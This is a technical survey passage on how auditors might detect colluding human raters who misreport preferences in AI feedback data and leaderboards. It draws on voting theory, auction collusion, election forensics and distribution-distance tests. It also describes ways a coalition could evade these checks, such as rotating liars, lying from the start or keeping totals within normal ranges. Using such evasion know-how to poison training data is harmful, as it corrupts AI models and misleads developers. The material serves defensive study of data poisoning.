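The simplest restriction is a known reference. If a trusted earlier group contained 2% BCA rankings, chance can't plausibly explain 25% among 100 new raters. But this shows only that the two groups differ. The developer may have started recruiting in another country, where people honestly like different styles. The reference may also contain the coalition's earlier lies, which would make the same lies look normal now. And if past experience puts the honest share anywhere between 0 and 30%, 25% isn't unusual.

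An auditor who doesn't know what honest raters think may still know that their views change slowly. In that case, a jump from no BCA reports to 25 within a week would stand out, and its date might help the auditor find the cause. This doesn't work against a coalition that has lied since the first day, or one whose members start lying one at a time over several months. Honest totals can also jump, for instance when the developer rewrites the instructions or updates the model whose outputs the raters compare.

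Another approach is to assume a structural model of how honest people choose. The Bradley–Terry model puts all the options on one scale, so the odds of A over C must equal the odds of A over B multiplied by the odds of B over C. From 62–38 and 78–22, it predicts about 85–15 for A against C. The honest count of 78–22 is fairly close to that, while the manipulated count of 53–47 fits much worse. But 25 raters whose true ranking was BCA would produce the same count and the same poor fit. Using the model to find liars therefore rules out by assumption the honest disagreement that the auditor was supposed to distinguish from lying.

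A weaker model assumes only that each honest rater has a consistent ranking. Under this model, honest raters can still produce a cycle, in which majorities prefer A to B, B to C and C to A. David McGarvey proved in 1953 that consistent rankings can produce every pattern of majorities. *Impossibility theorems involving weakenings of expansion consistency and resoluteness in voting* (2022) describes a construction that starts with one rater for each possible ranking, so that every pair is tied. With three options there are six raters. Changing BAC to ABC puts A ahead of B by 4–2 and leaves the other pairs tied. Changing CBA to BCA and ACB to CAB then completes the cycle, and all six raters still have consistent rankings.

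McGarvey's theorem applies when the number of raters can grow as needed. A panel of fixed size is more limited, and *Tournaments not inducible by five voters* (2026) gives a pattern of majorities among 23 options that five voters can never produce. The size of the majorities can also rule out consistent rankings. Any ranking agrees with at most two of the three statements "A over B", "B over C" and "C over A", so the three counts can't add up to more than 200 among 100 raters. If each count were 80, at least 40 raters must have given inconsistent answers. In the example, the sum is 162 before the lie and 187 after it. A coalition whose members submit complete rankings can't break the limit, however they rank the options. Honest raters can break it when they judge pairs separately, because different qualities may matter most in different comparisons, as *From RLHF to Direct Alignment* notes.

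Political scientists have met the same difficulty with real voters. In the spatial model of voting, each voter has an ideal position and chooses the closest candidate. *Do Voters Vote Ideologically?* (Degan and Merlo, 2008) proves that a vote in a single election can never contradict this model, because some ideal position fits any vote. Votes in several elections can contradict it if we know which votes came from the same person. Suppose that positions lie on a plane and there are three elections with two candidates each. In each election, a line separates the positions closer to one candidate from those closer to the other. Three lines divide the plane into at most seven regions, but there are eight ways to vote, so at least one combination of votes fits no position. In general, two-candidate elections can refute the model when there are more elections than dimensions.

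Totals don't show which votes came from the same person, so they can prove that somebody cast the impossible combination only when the shares for its three votes add up to more than 200%, the same limit as for cycles. Even linked votes may not reveal much. In an earlier version of the paper, Merlo and Degan (2007) found that sincere voting could explain virtually all the individual votes in their data on American presidential and congressional elections. Presumably, many strategic votes would also have been consistent with sincere voting.

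Questions with known answers provide evidence about the truth. For example, a developer might mix in pairs of answers in which one contains an obvious arithmetic mistake. The totals then show how many reports on these questions were wrong. However, a wrong report may be an honest mistake, and colluders who recognise such questions can answer them correctly and lie elsewhere. The method also doesn't work for most questions of taste, because they have no known answer.

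Finally, an auditor may assume that honest raters choose independently. Across many questions on which 100 independent raters each have a 62% chance of picking A, the count for A has a standard deviation of about 4.9. If 25 of them instead all follow one secret coin flip per question, which comes up A 62% of the time, the average count is still 62, but the standard deviation rises to 12.8. An auditor who has separate totals for each question can detect this increase. A coalition that always votes the same way escapes this test because it adds no variation. Shared influences on honest raters can also produce the same increase, since a correlation of about 0.06 between any two raters' picks spreads the counts out just as much.

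### Checking reports against an independent count

*Market tallies* (Vaccari, 2026) studies how much outside information it takes to expose false reports in a market where sellers know the quality of their goods and buyers know how much they value quality. A source with its own records, such as a registry, knows how many participants there are of each type and publishes a number calculated from those counts. The participants then report their types. The organiser does the same calculation with the reported types and cancels all trade if the result differs from the published number.

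With two qualities and two types of buyer, the published number only needs to show whether the number of high-quality sellers plus the number of high-value buyers is odd or even. A single false report changes that sum by one, which switches it from odd to even or back. With more types, the number of possible announcements has to match the number of seller types or buyer types, whichever is larger, but it doesn't grow with the number of participants.

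The records must be independent of the reports. Vaccari proves that no procedure based on reports alone can accept the truth in every market and also reject every set of reports that contradicts the true tally. This is impossible because participants in one market can submit exactly the reports that would be true in another. The same identification problem arises with raters.

Publishing each type's count as a remainder after division by $r+1$ is enough to expose a coalition of up to $r$ members. A lie that leaves every remainder unchanged must change each affected count by at least $r+1$, which takes at least $r+1$ liars. In the example, a trusted source who knew the raters' true rankings could expose a coalition of up to 25 raters by publishing the remainders after division by 26.

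| Ranking | True count (remainder) | After 25 lies | After 26 lies |
|---|---|---|---|
| ABC | 40 (14) | 40 (14) | 40 (14) |
| BAC | 38 (12) | 13 (13) | 12 (12) |
| BCA | 0 (0) | 25 (25) | 26 (0) |
| CAB | 22 (22) | 22 (22) | 22 (22) |

The check catches 25 liars, but 26 pass unnoticed. The full counts would have exposed both coalitions.

Nobody can detect swapped reports from totals alone. If one rater's true ranking is ABC and another's is BCA, and each submits the other's ranking, both reports are false but every total stays the same. Participants in Vaccari's market can gain from such a swap because each receives the trade and price assigned to the type they report. If the organiser treats participants alike, a larger group can also gain by arranging themselves in a circle and each reporting the next person's type, provided everyone likes the next person's trade at least as much as their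 own and someone likes it more.

An exchange is mostly harmless for preference data. The auditor can't see it in the totals, but Borda and other rules that depend only on totals pick the same winner with or without it. The exchange would matter if the developer gave some raters more weight, paid raters according to their answers, or trained separate models for different groups.

The independent count is much harder to carry over because, while an inspector can examine a used car, there is no record of people's true preferences. The developer could interview a random sample of raters in a setting where they have no reason to lie, much as X compares a note's overall score with one from a random sample of contributors. That would give only an estimate, and an error of one rater can change a remainder, so the developer would have to compare whole distributions and allow for sampling error. Honest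 raters also sometimes pick inconsistently, whereas Vaccari's participants have fixed types.

Publishing percentages instead of counts also loses information. Vaccari shows that in an idealized market with infinitely many participants, a single false report doesn't change the shares. A coalition that made up a quarter of the market would still change them.

### When each rater's record looks normal

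An auditor with access to individual records might check whether each rater behaves normally. Xu, Wu and colleagues (2026) prove in *Collusion with Competitive Marginals* that such checks can fail completely, however long the records are. They study repeated auctions in which the highest bidder wins and pays the amount bid. Public information explains part of each bid, and the rest looks random. Colluding bidders link the random-looking parts of their bids, for instance by putting public data about the auction and a shared secret key into the same formula. They don't need to exchange messages during the auctions.

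Each colluder's bids have the same distribution as without collusion, but the colluders now tend to bid high or low together. The seller loses money because only the highest bid counts, and it is lower on average when bids move together. If two bidders each draw a bid uniformly between 0 and 1, the higher bid averages 2/3 when the draws are independent and 1/2 when they are identical.

The total variation distance between one bidder's honest and collusive records is zero, so any test on that record alone flags a colluder exactly as often as it flags an honest bidder. In simulations with eight bidders, two of whom colluded, Xu and colleagues found that tests on single bidders did no better than this for up to 20,000 rounds, while a test that compared pairs of bidders found the collusion with near certainty. To stay hidden from single-bidder tests, the colluders need a fresh random signal in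 every round. If the signal persists, a colluder's bids start to resemble that colluder's earlier bids, and a test on one record can detect this.

The 25 raters with the secret coin are a close parallel. Each picks A 62% of the time, in no suspicious order. Yet B gets a majority on about 29% of the questions, compared with 0.5% if all 100 raters choose independently. An auditor who checked the raters one by one would find nothing, but would see the extra variation in the totals for each question. Adding all the questions together would hide the effect, because A's overall share stays at 62%.

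A coalition that wants a particular result can't pick by coin flip, though. It has to pick B on the questions it cares about, so its members' picks will depend on the topic. An auditor who knew what a rater honestly thought about the topic could in principle find that pattern by testing that rater alone. The theorem is a closer fit for raters who collude for pay. Suppose the developer rewards raters for agreeing with a partner. Two honest raters who each pick A 62% of the time agree on about 53% of questions, while two who follow the same coin flips always agree and don't have to read anything.

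Leaderboards have a related problem. Fleisig and colleagues suggest looking for voters whose votes always help the same model, but they note that manipulation is still hard to detect when it is spread across a group of users.

Comparing pairs of participants can't establish that they are lying either, because honest participants can be correlated too. Xu and colleagues had 20 language models from 19 developers bid in simulated auctions, each under three different prompts. After removing what the visible features of the orders could explain, they found an average correlation of 0.053 (95% interval 0.030 to 0.078) between two agents running the same model, and 0.0001 between agents running different models. The same-model correlation is weak, and it shrank when the models answered more randomly, but it arose without collusion. The same might happen between raters who ask the same chatbot for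 advice.

Xu and colleagues found much stronger correlations in 77,684 bids that 39 bidders made over 24 days of auctions for the right to assemble blocks of transactions on the Ethereum blockchain. A test would have to ignore any correlation below 0.81 to flag only 5% of the pairs with no known common operator. Excluding pairs that bid at the same moment, on the unproven assumption that they share equipment, lowered this threshold to 0.50. A longer record doesn't lower it, because the similarity is real rather than a result of sampling error. Preference data probably have their own threshold, set by shared instructions and tools, but the auction figures can't show how high it is.

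### Unusual, coordinated or false?

Xu and colleagues found that the most tightly linked bidders in the Ethereum data were five pairs, with correlations of up to 0.992, that almost never outbid each other. In each pair, both identities belonged to a single operator, which is lawful. A test for conspiracy would have flagged these pairs first because their bids were coordinated, even though the coordination came from shared ownership.

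An accusation of collusive misreporting combines three claims: that the totals are unusual, that the raters coordinated, and that their reports were false. Each needs its own evidence. An auditor needs only a reference for comparison to show that totals are unusual. But honest newcomers can also produce unusual totals, and a careful coalition can keep its totals within the normal range.

Coordination means that reports match more closely than shared tastes and instructions would explain. Totals for one question can hardly show this. The 25 BCA reports in the example look coordinated, but 40 other raters also submitted identical rankings, and only six rankings are possible. Totals for many questions can reveal extra variation, but a shared influence may have caused it. Coordinated reports can also be true. Members of a patients' group might agree to sign up as raters together and then each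 say what they really think about a chatbot's medical advice.

To show that reports were false, an auditor needs evidence of what the raters believed. False reports don't require coordination, since a bored rater who clicks at random submits many of them alone. The best evidence may not be statistical. A leaked message in which 25 supporters of B agree to rank A last would establish both the agreement and the intended lie, even if the totals looked ordinary.

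## If every report is visible, can the possible liars be listed?

An auditor who sees every report can often list the groups that might have gained by lying, and under the Borda rule this takes very little calculation. But the list includes everyone whose report would have helped them if it were a lie, even those who reported honestly. Dey, Misra and Narahari (2015) introduced the method in *Detecting Possible Manipulators in Elections*. They argued that attempts to prevent manipulation had not fully succeeded, so researchers should also try to detect it after the vote.

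### Who counts as a possible manipulator?

Suppose the reported ballots elected option $x$. Dey and colleagues call a group of raters a coalition of possible manipulators if its members could have had true rankings, different from their ballots, that all place $x$ above some other option $y$ and would have elected $y$ if submitted while everyone else's ballots stayed the same. If those were their true rankings, lying changed the winner from $y$ to $x$, which every member prefers. They assume everyone outside the group is honest.

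This leads to four computational problems, depending on what the auditor already knows.

| | Honest winner known | Honest winner unknown |
|---|---|---|
| Suspects named | Could these raters have kept $y$ from winning by lying? | Could these raters have kept any option from winning by lying? |
| No suspects | Could any group of at most $k$ raters have kept $y$ from winning? | Could any group of at most $k$ raters have kept any option from winning? |

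An auditor might know the honest winner from another source. Dey and colleagues give examples from sport, such as the 2012 Olympic badminton match between South Korea and China, in which the authorities disqualified the teams for losing deliberately. An auditor of human feedback would rarely know which option should have won, but could try each one in turn as the honest winner.

### The test under Borda

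To check a named group of suspects, the auditor needs to try only one set of true rankings for each $y$. A suspect's true ranking has to place $x$ above $y$, so it gives $x$ at least one more point than $y$. The best ranking for $y$ therefore puts $x$ first and $y$ second. The auditor gives every suspect such a ranking and keeps the other options in the order the suspect reported. None of those options moves up, and $x$ doesn't move down, so only $y$ can overtake $x$. If $y$ overtakes $x$, the group fits the definition. If it doesn't, no other permitted rankings would have elected $y$ either.

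Without suspects, the auditor works out how much ground $y$ would gain on $x$ if a given ballot were replaced in this way:

$$\Delta = (\text{points for } x - \text{points for } y) - 1$$

Only ballots that place $x$ at least two places above $y$ have a positive $\Delta$. The auditor adds the positive values, largest first, until they cover $x$'s lead. The number of ballots used is the size of the smallest possible coalition. As printed, Dey and colleagues' test adds the $k$ largest values even when some are negative. This can miss a small coalition when $k$ is large, so the sum should stop at the last positive value.

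In the 100-rater example, B beats A by 116 to 115 after the lie. With A as the suspected honest winner, the ballots have these values:

| Reported ranking | Number of raters | $\Delta$ per rater |
|---|---|---|
| ABC | 40 | −2 |
| BAC | 13 | 0 |
| BCA | 25 | +1 |
| CAB | 22 | −2 |

A needs two more points to win outright, so any two of the 25 raters who reported BCA fit the definition. If their true ranking was BAC, honest ballots from both would have given A 117 points and B 116. An honest ballot from only one of them would have produced a tie. No group made up only of the other 75 raters fits, because none of their ballots has a positive $\Delta$. C trails B by 47 points, which is more than any group's misreporting could account for.

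The test identifies no possible liars in the original honest ballots, where A wins by 24 points. None of those ballots ranks A two places above B, and the raters who rank A two places above C could close only 40 of the 96 points between A and C.

The list for the manipulated ballots is long, though. There are 300 pairs among the 25 raters, and more than 33 million groups of two or more, only one of which is the real coalition. The definition also allows groups with irrelevant members. The 13 raters who reported BAC can join any qualifying group and it will still qualify, and a rater who reported ABC can join any four who reported BCA. All 100 raters therefore belong to some possible coalition. An auditor can avoid this by listing only groups that would stop qualifying if any member left, which leaves the 300 pairs.

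### Why is detection sometimes easier than lying?

Finding a successful lie for a coalition is NP-complete under Borda because the liars have to keep every rival below their favourite at once. But the auditor starts from ballots on which $x$ has already beaten all its rivals, and only has to check whether $y$ could have overtaken $x$. The same argument works for any points-based rule in which the points gap between first and second place is no larger than the gap between any other neighbouring places.

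Dey and colleagues obtained the following results for suspects named in advance. "Easy" means an efficient method exists, and "hard" means the problem is NP-complete.

| Voting rule | One suspect | Group, honest winner known | Group, honest winner unknown |
|---|---|---|---|
| Borda | Easy | Easy | Easy |
| $k$-approval | Easy | Easy | Easy |
| Points-based rules in general | Easy | Open | Open |
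| Bucklin | Easy | Easy | Easy |
| Maximin | Easy | Hard | Open |
| Single transferable vote | Hard | Hard | Hard |

Under $k$-approval, each ballot gives one point to every option in its top $k$ places. Bucklin's rule counts how many places from the top of the ballots must be read before a majority include an option, and the option with the lowest count wins. Maximin scores each option by its worst head-to-head result. An auditor without suspects can also search efficiently for a possible coalition under Borda and $k$-approval. Dey and colleagues show this for Bucklin's rule only when the coalition's size has a fixed upper limit.

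Under single transferable vote (STV), it is computationally hard to check whether even one suspect could have lied, and it is also hard for one liar to manipulate the result. The proof uses a puzzle called exact cover, in which the task is to choose committees from a list of three-person committees so that everyone sits on exactly one chosen committee. Dey and colleagues construct an election with a pair of options for each committee. The suspect's assumed true ranking determines which option in each pair is eliminated first, and this determines which committees are chosen. The suspected honest winner wins only if the chosen committees solve the puzzle.

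This is a worst-case result, like those on finding a lie. An auditor checking one suspect could probably use a fast search like Walsh's for a single liar, since the only added condition is that the true ranking must place $x$ above $y$.

### Honest raters on the list

If the 25 raters in the example truly hold the ranking BCA, the auditor gets the same 300 pairs. The test uses only the reported rankings, so in a single vote it could run just as well on anonymous counts of whole rankings. It therefore can't reveal lying, for the same reason that totals can't. Dey and colleagues accept this and speak only of *possible* manipulators, because a voter can always claim to have been honest and nobody else knows the voter's real preferences.

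In a large and evenly divided pool, the test would flag someone in nearly every honest vote. Suppose 10,000 honest raters rank three options at random. About a sixth of them, or 1,667, will put the winner first and the runner-up last. Each of these ballots has a $\Delta$ of 1, and the gap between two options is typically only about 141 points, so there are almost always enough such raters to make up a possible coalition.

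The test can also miss real collusion. Suppose that, instead of the original lie, 13 of the 40 raters whose true ranking is ABC take a bribe to report BAC. B then wins by 129 to 127, but no group fits the definition, because it covers only people who prefer the new winner and the bribed raters really prefer A. The definition also requires the lie to have changed the winner, so the test flags nobody when a smaller coalition only narrows A's lead.

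An auditor can't flag possible liars from a single comparison between two outputs, because nobody gains by lying when there are only two options. The auditor would have to collect rankings of at least three outputs, or combine each rater's picks across several pairs.

### Could repeated flags count as evidence?

Dey and colleagues suggest looking at many votes by roughly the same people. A voter or group that the test flags repeatedly might deserve suspicion, particularly if the flags are statistically significant, as the conference version of the paper adds. The paper doesn't give a significance test, and it leaves for future work how many honest voters the method would flag.

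An auditor would need to know how often honest raters get flagged. If there are again three options and random rankings, and the auditor flags a rater each time they put the winner first and the runner-up last, an honest rater can expect about ten flags in 60 votes. The chance of 20 or more is roughly one in 800, so reaching 20 would be strong evidence against a rater the auditor already suspected for another reason. But among 10,000 honest raters, about a dozen would reach 20 flags by chance, so an auditor who searches the whole pool needs a higher threshold.

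This calculation also assumes that each rater's votes are independent, but real raters' tastes persist from one vote to the next. A rater who loves short answers and hates flattery will honestly rank a short answer first and a flattering one last every time. If short answers often win and flattering ones often come second, the rater will be flagged repeatedly for the same sincere opinion. For repeated flags to count as evidence, the auditor would have to compare each rater with honest people who have similar tastes, but the auditor doesn't know those tastes.

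A large coalition could keep each member's flag count down by having members take turns lying. If it has 1,400 members and needs about 140 false ballots per vote, each member only has to lie in one vote in ten. Over 60 votes, that adds at most six flags to the ten an honest rater could expect.

An earlier method for sports compares actual results with expected ones, a comparison that this proposal lacks. Russell and van Beek, in *Detecting Manipulation in Cup and Round Robin Sports Competitions*, assume that experts can say which team should win each match. They then look for coalitions whose unexpected defeats follow an efficient plan for giving the title to the eventual winner. In a cup, for example, a team might lose to a weaker opponent because that opponent can beat the favourite in a later round. Each fixed match increases the risk of exposure, so a coalition has a reason to fix as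 few as possible. This helps to distinguish a plan from a series of accidental upsets.

Russell and van Beek tested the method on real and randomly generated competitions. When they planted a coalition, they could almost always identify it quickly. When upsets occurred only at random, the method often flagged nobody, or produced only a few accusations that were easy to dismiss. They describe its results as a starting point for an investigation, not as proof of dishonesty. A version for raters would need a prediction of how each rater would honestly answer each question. A rater's past reports might supply that prediction, if the rater hadn't been lying all along.

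Little later work seems to have taken up the idea of possible manipulators. Dey's thesis, *Resolving the Complexity of Some Fundamental Problems in Computational Social Choice* (2017), presents the same algorithms and hardness proofs. Apparently no one has measured the false-flag rate on real ballots.

### The margin of victory

The margin of victory, a related measure, has had more practical use. It is the smallest number of ballots that someone would have to change to alter the result, regardless of who cast them or what those voters believe. In the honest version of the example, the margin is eight, because changing eight ballots from ABC to BCA would bring B level with A. After the 25 lies, the margin is one.

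Xia's *Computing the Margin of Victory for Various Voting Rules* shows that the margin is easy to compute for Borda and every other points-based rule. Under STV, it is NP-complete even to decide whether changing one ballot would change the winner. But *Efficient Computation of Exact IRV Margins*, by Blom, Teague and colleagues, describes a search that finds exact margins for the single-winner form of STV considerably faster than earlier methods.

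Election officials in the United States compare a sample of electronic votes with paper records, and they have to check more of them when the margin is narrow. *Algorithms for Destructive Shift Bribery* (2018) goes further and proposes that it can be a sign of tampering if voters could be bribed cheaply to unseat the winner. This seems a weak sign, because honest but evenly divided voters often produce narrow margins too. Xia proved that when voters draw their rankings independently from one distribution, the margin in a large election is almost always roughly proportional to either the number of votes or its square root. A coalition can also widen the margin by telling more lies than it needs to win.

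Huang, Shen and colleagues (2025), in *Dropping Just a Handful of Preferences Can Change Top Large Language Model Rankings*, apply a similar idea to leaderboards of AI models, asking how few votes they would have to delete to change the top of the ranking. Trying every subset would take far too long, so they estimate each vote's effect on the gap between two models, delete the most influential votes and refit the Bradley–Terry model. They report a change only if the refit confirms it, but the method can miss some fragile rankings. On a dataset of about 50,000 votes, the check took under three minutes on a personal computer.

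Deleting 0.003% of the votes was enough to change the top model on Chatbot Arena (later renamed LMArena). Rankings from MT-bench, which uses expert raters and carefully designed prompts, were notably more robust. The method identifies the votes responsible, but Huang and colleagues stress that those votes were not necessarily cast in bad faith. When two models are nearly level, a few sincere votes can decide which comes first. A developer could still use the identified votes to choose which raters to ask for a second judgement.

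## What do statistical tests on totals detect, and how reliably?

Statistical tests on totals reliably detect false reports that are numerous or that repeatedly push the totals in the same direction. They usually miss a single small push, even one that changes the result. Honest raters could have produced almost any totals, so every test needs a reference to compare them against, and it works only as long as that reference stays accurate.

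### One count against a known reference

Suppose an auditor knows that half of honest raters prefer A to B, and suspects that someone is adding false reports for A. Among $n$ independent honest reports, the share for A averages 50% and has a standard deviation of $0.5/\sqrt{n}$. For a false-alarm rate of 1%, the auditor raises an alarm only if the share is more than 2.33 standard deviations above 50%. To have 90% power, the test needs the manipulated share to lie, on average, another 1.28 standard deviations above that line. A shift of size $\delta$ must therefore span 3.61 standard deviations, which gives

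$$n \ge \left(\frac{3.61 \times 0.5}{\delta}\right)^2 \approx \frac{3.25}{\delta^2}$$

A shift of five percentage points takes about 1,300 reports to detect, and a shift of one point takes about 32,500, or 25 times as many.

The lie in the 100-rater example is much larger. It lowers A's count against C from 78 to 53, while chance typically changes that count by about four. An auditor who knew the honest split would catch the lie almost every time, but only by testing that pair, because the other counts don't change.

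Auditors seldom know exactly how honest reports would split. In elections, an exit poll can provide an estimate. In *Effect of influence in voter models*, Paul, Roy and Deb (2022) construct some tests for interference in a two-candidate vote that use exit polls and others that instead assume interference has a cost. A developer could use a trusted sample of raters in place of an exit poll, but the sample's random error increases the number of reports needed. If the sample is as large as the group under test, detecting a one-point shift takes about 65,000 reports from each.

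Even unlimited reports wouldn't expose a one-point shift from 50% if honest support for A could be anywhere from 49% to 51%.

### Missing the votes that matter

Suppose 10,000 raters are each equally likely to favor A or B, and someone bribes 100 supporters of B to report A. The honest count for A averages 5,000 with a standard deviation of 50, so a test with a 1% false-alarm rate flags counts above 5,116. The bribes add 100 to A's count, or two standard deviations. They change the winner if A's honest count would have been between 4,900 and 5,000, which happens about 48% of the time.

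The test misses all of these cases. If A would have lost without the bribes, its honest count was below 5,000, so the bribes leave it below 5,100, which is too low to trigger an alarm. The test raises an alarm about 37% of the time, but only when A's honest count was above 5,016, so A would have won anyway.

The test is much better at protecting a clear lead. If only 45% of honest raters prefer A, an honest pool of 10,000 gives A 4,500 votes on average, and a coalition needs about 500 false reports, or ten standard deviations, to give A a majority. An auditor who knows the 45% figure is very unlikely to miss a shift that large. In a pool of this size, a coalition can overturn the expected result without crossing the alarm line only if honest support for A is within about 1.2 percentage points of 50%. A larger pool doesn't solve the problem in an evenly split vote, because the number of false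 reports that can swing the vote and the number that can go undetected both grow with the square root of the pool size.

A small coalition is easier to detect if it misreports in several votes. If it switches 100 reports in each of four such votes, it adds 400 to A's combined count. The standard deviation only doubles, from 50 to 100, because independent errors partly cancel. The shift of 400 is therefore four standard deviations, and a test with the same false-alarm rate detects it about 95% of the time. But the combined count doesn't show which of the four results the false reports changed.

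Adding up the counts works only if the auditor knows which way the coalition is pushing in each vote. A coalition that favours A in two votes and B in the other two leaves the expected sum unchanged. The auditor can instead square each vote's deviation before adding, so direction no longer matters. This weaker test catches the same four shifts about 78% of the time.

### When raters answer as a bloc

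A coalition can also make totals vary too much from question to question, as the 25 raters with the secret coin did. If each of $n$ independent raters picks A with probability $p$, the count for A has a variance of $np(1-p)$. A bloc of $m$ raters who always give the same answer contributes $m^2p(1-p)$ instead of $mp(1-p)$, because their choices all move together. The variance of the total is then larger by a factor of

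$$1 + \frac{m(m-1)}{n}$$

If 10 of 100 raters give identical answers, the other 90 contribute 90 units to the variance of the total and the bloc contributes 100, so the variance is 190 instead of 100. About 60 questions are enough to detect this increase with a 1% false-alarm rate and 90% power.

Among 10,000 raters, the same bloc of ten would be nearly undetectable because it raises the variance by less than 1%. Doubling the variance would take a bloc of about 100.

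The calculation also assumes that the auditor knows the honest share for each question. If 50% of honest raters prefer A on one question and 70% on the next, the counts will differ by about 20 even without a coalition. Shared influences on honest raters remain a problem, because a correlation of only 0.009 between any two of them would have the same effect as the bloc of ten.

### Fraud in election results

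Researchers have long looked for fraud in election totals by comparing polling stations with one another. Suppose a station has 1,000 registered voters, and 600 of them vote, 300 for the governing party. If officials add 300 ballots for that party, turnout rises from 60% to 90% and the party's share rises from 50% to 67%. When officials do this at some stations but not others, the party's share is unusually high at the stations where turnout is unusually high. *Statistical detection of systematic election irregularities* (Klimek et al., 2012) modelled this pattern and concluded that systematic ballot stuffing was a good explanation for reported irregularities in Russian elections.

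Honest voters can also produce a link between turnout and party support, for example if the party is popular in villages where nearly everyone votes. Comparing stations therefore relies on an assumption about how honest stations differ, instead of an outside reference. That assumption matters most when researchers estimate what the honest result would have been. *Election forensic analysis of the Turkish Constitutional Referendum 2017* (2017) found statistically significant signs of ballot stuffing and voter rigging, and concluded that the irregularities had decided the outcome. The evidence that some stations were unusual doesn't depend on estimating the honest result, which is harder.

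Researchers can rarely check such conclusions against direct evidence. *A dual approach to proving electoral fraud using statistics and forensic evidence* (2024) did so for a set of municipal elections, using recorded evidence of fraud, or of its absence, for every polling station. The statistical results largely matched the recordings. But where officials had tried to disguise the fraud, it could take several different tests to reveal it fully.

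Digit tests have been more controversial. In many collections of numbers, low digits are more common than high ones, a pattern known as Benford's law. The political scientist Walter Mebane proposed in 2006 that the second digits of vote counts could help reveal fraud. Joseph Deckert, Mikhail Myagkov and Peter Ordeshook objected in 2011 that the law did no better than a coin toss at detecting fraud, both in simulations and in elections whose honesty they thought they could judge from other evidence. Mebane replied that their simulations had little to do with real elections and that a proper test must allow for ordinary features such as strategic voting. He accepted that the usefulness of digit tests was still an open question.

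In 2012, Bernd Beber and Alexandra Scacco proposed a test of last digits. In honestly reported counts of reasonable size, each digit from 0 to 9 should appear in the last place about equally often, while people who invent numbers tend to favour some digits over others.

Digit tests are probably of little use against colluding raters. They detect signs that someone made up or altered totals, but a feedback system counts the reports automatically. If 25 raters lie, the computer still adds their reports correctly, so the digits of the total may look normal. Turnout tests might work for public leaderboards, where people choose whether to vote, but not for paid work in which the developer decides how many reports to collect.

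### Comparing whole distributions

A coalition of raters can distort the distribution of scores without changing the average. For example, replacing two three-star ratings with a one and a five leaves the average unchanged. Guo, Hu and Zhang (2026), in *Principled Detection of Coordinated Manipulation from Aggregate Distortion and Account Reuse*, developed a method that can catch such changes. It first compares the distribution of a batch of reports with a reference, without using the raters' identities. It looks at who took part only after that result is fixed, so suspicions about particular accounts can't influence which batches count as unusual.

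The method uses the Wasserstein-1 distance, which measures how far ratings must move, on average, to turn one distribution into another. If six of 30 ratings go from four stars to five, the distance between the old and new distributions is 6/30, or 0.2 stars. For ratings from one to five, the distance between distributions $P$ and $Q$ is

$$W_1(P,Q) = \sum_{k=1}^{4} |F_P(k) - F_Q(k)|$$

where $F_P(k)$ is the share of ratings in $P$ with $k$ stars or fewer.

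A distance is never negative, and honest ratings hardly ever match their reference exactly. An auditor who added up these distances over many batches would see the sum keep rising even if nobody lied. Guo and colleagues therefore subtract the distance that chance produces on average when everyone is honest. If $H$ is the distribution in the batch, $R$ is the reference and $n$ is the number of reports, the evidence from the batch is

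$$d = W_1(H,R) - b(n)$$

where $b(n)$ is the average distance between $R$ and $n$ honest reports drawn from it.

If each batch has 30 reports comparing A with B and the reference is 50–50, the distance is the gap between A's share and 50%. This gap averages 0.072 when raters are honest. A batch with 18 reports for A has a gap of 0.10, so its evidence is 0.10 − 0.072 = +0.028. An evenly split batch has no gap, so its evidence is −0.072. Over many honest batches, the positive and negative values cancel. In a simulation without colluders, the raw distance averaged 0.045 per batch, while the evidence averaged almost exactly zero.

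Smaller batches differ more from the reference by chance, so batch size matters. The auditor also has to allow for repeated checks, because a test with a 1% false-alarm rate, run every week on independent data, has a 41% chance of flagging an honest pool at least once in a year. Zhang's technical report *Channel-Calibrated Aggregate Monitoring for Coordinated Manipulation* (2026) covers this kind of continuous monitoring. According to Guo and colleagues, it develops a way to calibrate the test to the form in which the auditor receives the totals and to track deviations over time.

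### From unusual batches to suspicious accounts

In the second stage, the auditor consults the participation records and adds up the evidence for each account. If account $u$ gave $a_{u,t}$ reports in batch $t$, its score is

$$S_u = \sum_t a_{u,t}\, d_t$$

A rater who gave one report in each of three batches with evidence of 0.10, 0.03 and −0.07 has a score of 0.06, regardless of what the rater reported. After one manipulated batch, an honest rater who took part has the same score as a colluder who gave the same number of reports. The method relies on colluders taking part in distorted batches more often than honest raters do.

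Suppose that both groups are equally active overall, but colluders take part only while a campaign is running. Let $p$ be the fraction of batches with a campaign, $q$ the chance that an honest account takes part in any given batch, and $\mu_1$ and $\mu_0$ the average evidence with and without a campaign. If no single account has much effect on a batch's totals, a colluder's expected lead over an honest account grows in each batch by

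$$\Delta = q(1-p)(\mu_1 - \mu_0)$$

All of a colluder's reports fall in campaign batches, compared with a fraction $p$ of an honest rater's. The difference disappears as $p$ approaches 1. Guo and colleagues also prove that if a colluder's expected lead over an honest account keeps growing at or above some fixed rate, the chance that the colluder fails to outscore that account shrinks exponentially with the number of batches. Halving that rate quadruples the number of batches their bound requires, just as halving a shift quadruples the number of reports needed to detect it in a single count.

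They tested this in a simulation with 20,000 honest and 2,000 colluding accounts over 4,000 batches. Honest accounts took part in 4% of the batches at random. The colluders took turns, so they were as active overall as honest accounts, and their reports averaged half a standard deviation higher. The results below are ROC-AUC values, which give the chance that a randomly chosen colluder scores higher than a randomly chosen honest account. A value of 0.5 is no better than guessing.

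| Share of batches with a campaign | ROC-AUC of the evidence score |
|---|---|
| 20% | 1.000 |
| 70% | 0.994 |
| 80% | 0.926 |
| 90% | 0.742 |
| 100% | 0.507 |

In the bottom row, the totals are still distorted, and the average evidence per batch is clearly positive. But everyone takes part in equally distorted batches, so the scores can't separate colluders from honest accounts. The scores can even rank honest accounts as more suspicious than colluders. When the campaign ran all the time and colluders were half as active as honest accounts, the ROC-AUC fell to 0.103 because honest accounts took part in more of the distorted batches.

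A coalition of paid raters could easily resemble the bottom row, because if the same people work every day, nearly every batch will probably include some who are lying. The developer might detect collusion more reliably by varying which raters work together, so that some batches contain many colluders and others few. Guo and colleagues didn't test this, and the differences between batches might be too small to help.

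### Planted manipulation in Amazon reviews

To test against a more realistic background, Guo and colleagues altered a copy of real Amazon reviews of home and kitchen products. They built each product's reference mainly from its first 120 ratings. In each of 30 runs, they sampled 2,000 products, chose a later batch of 30 reviews for each, and raised six ratings of less than five stars to five. They assigned the false ratings to invented accounts. These experiments test planted manipulation of product reviews, not real collusion or judgements of AI outputs.

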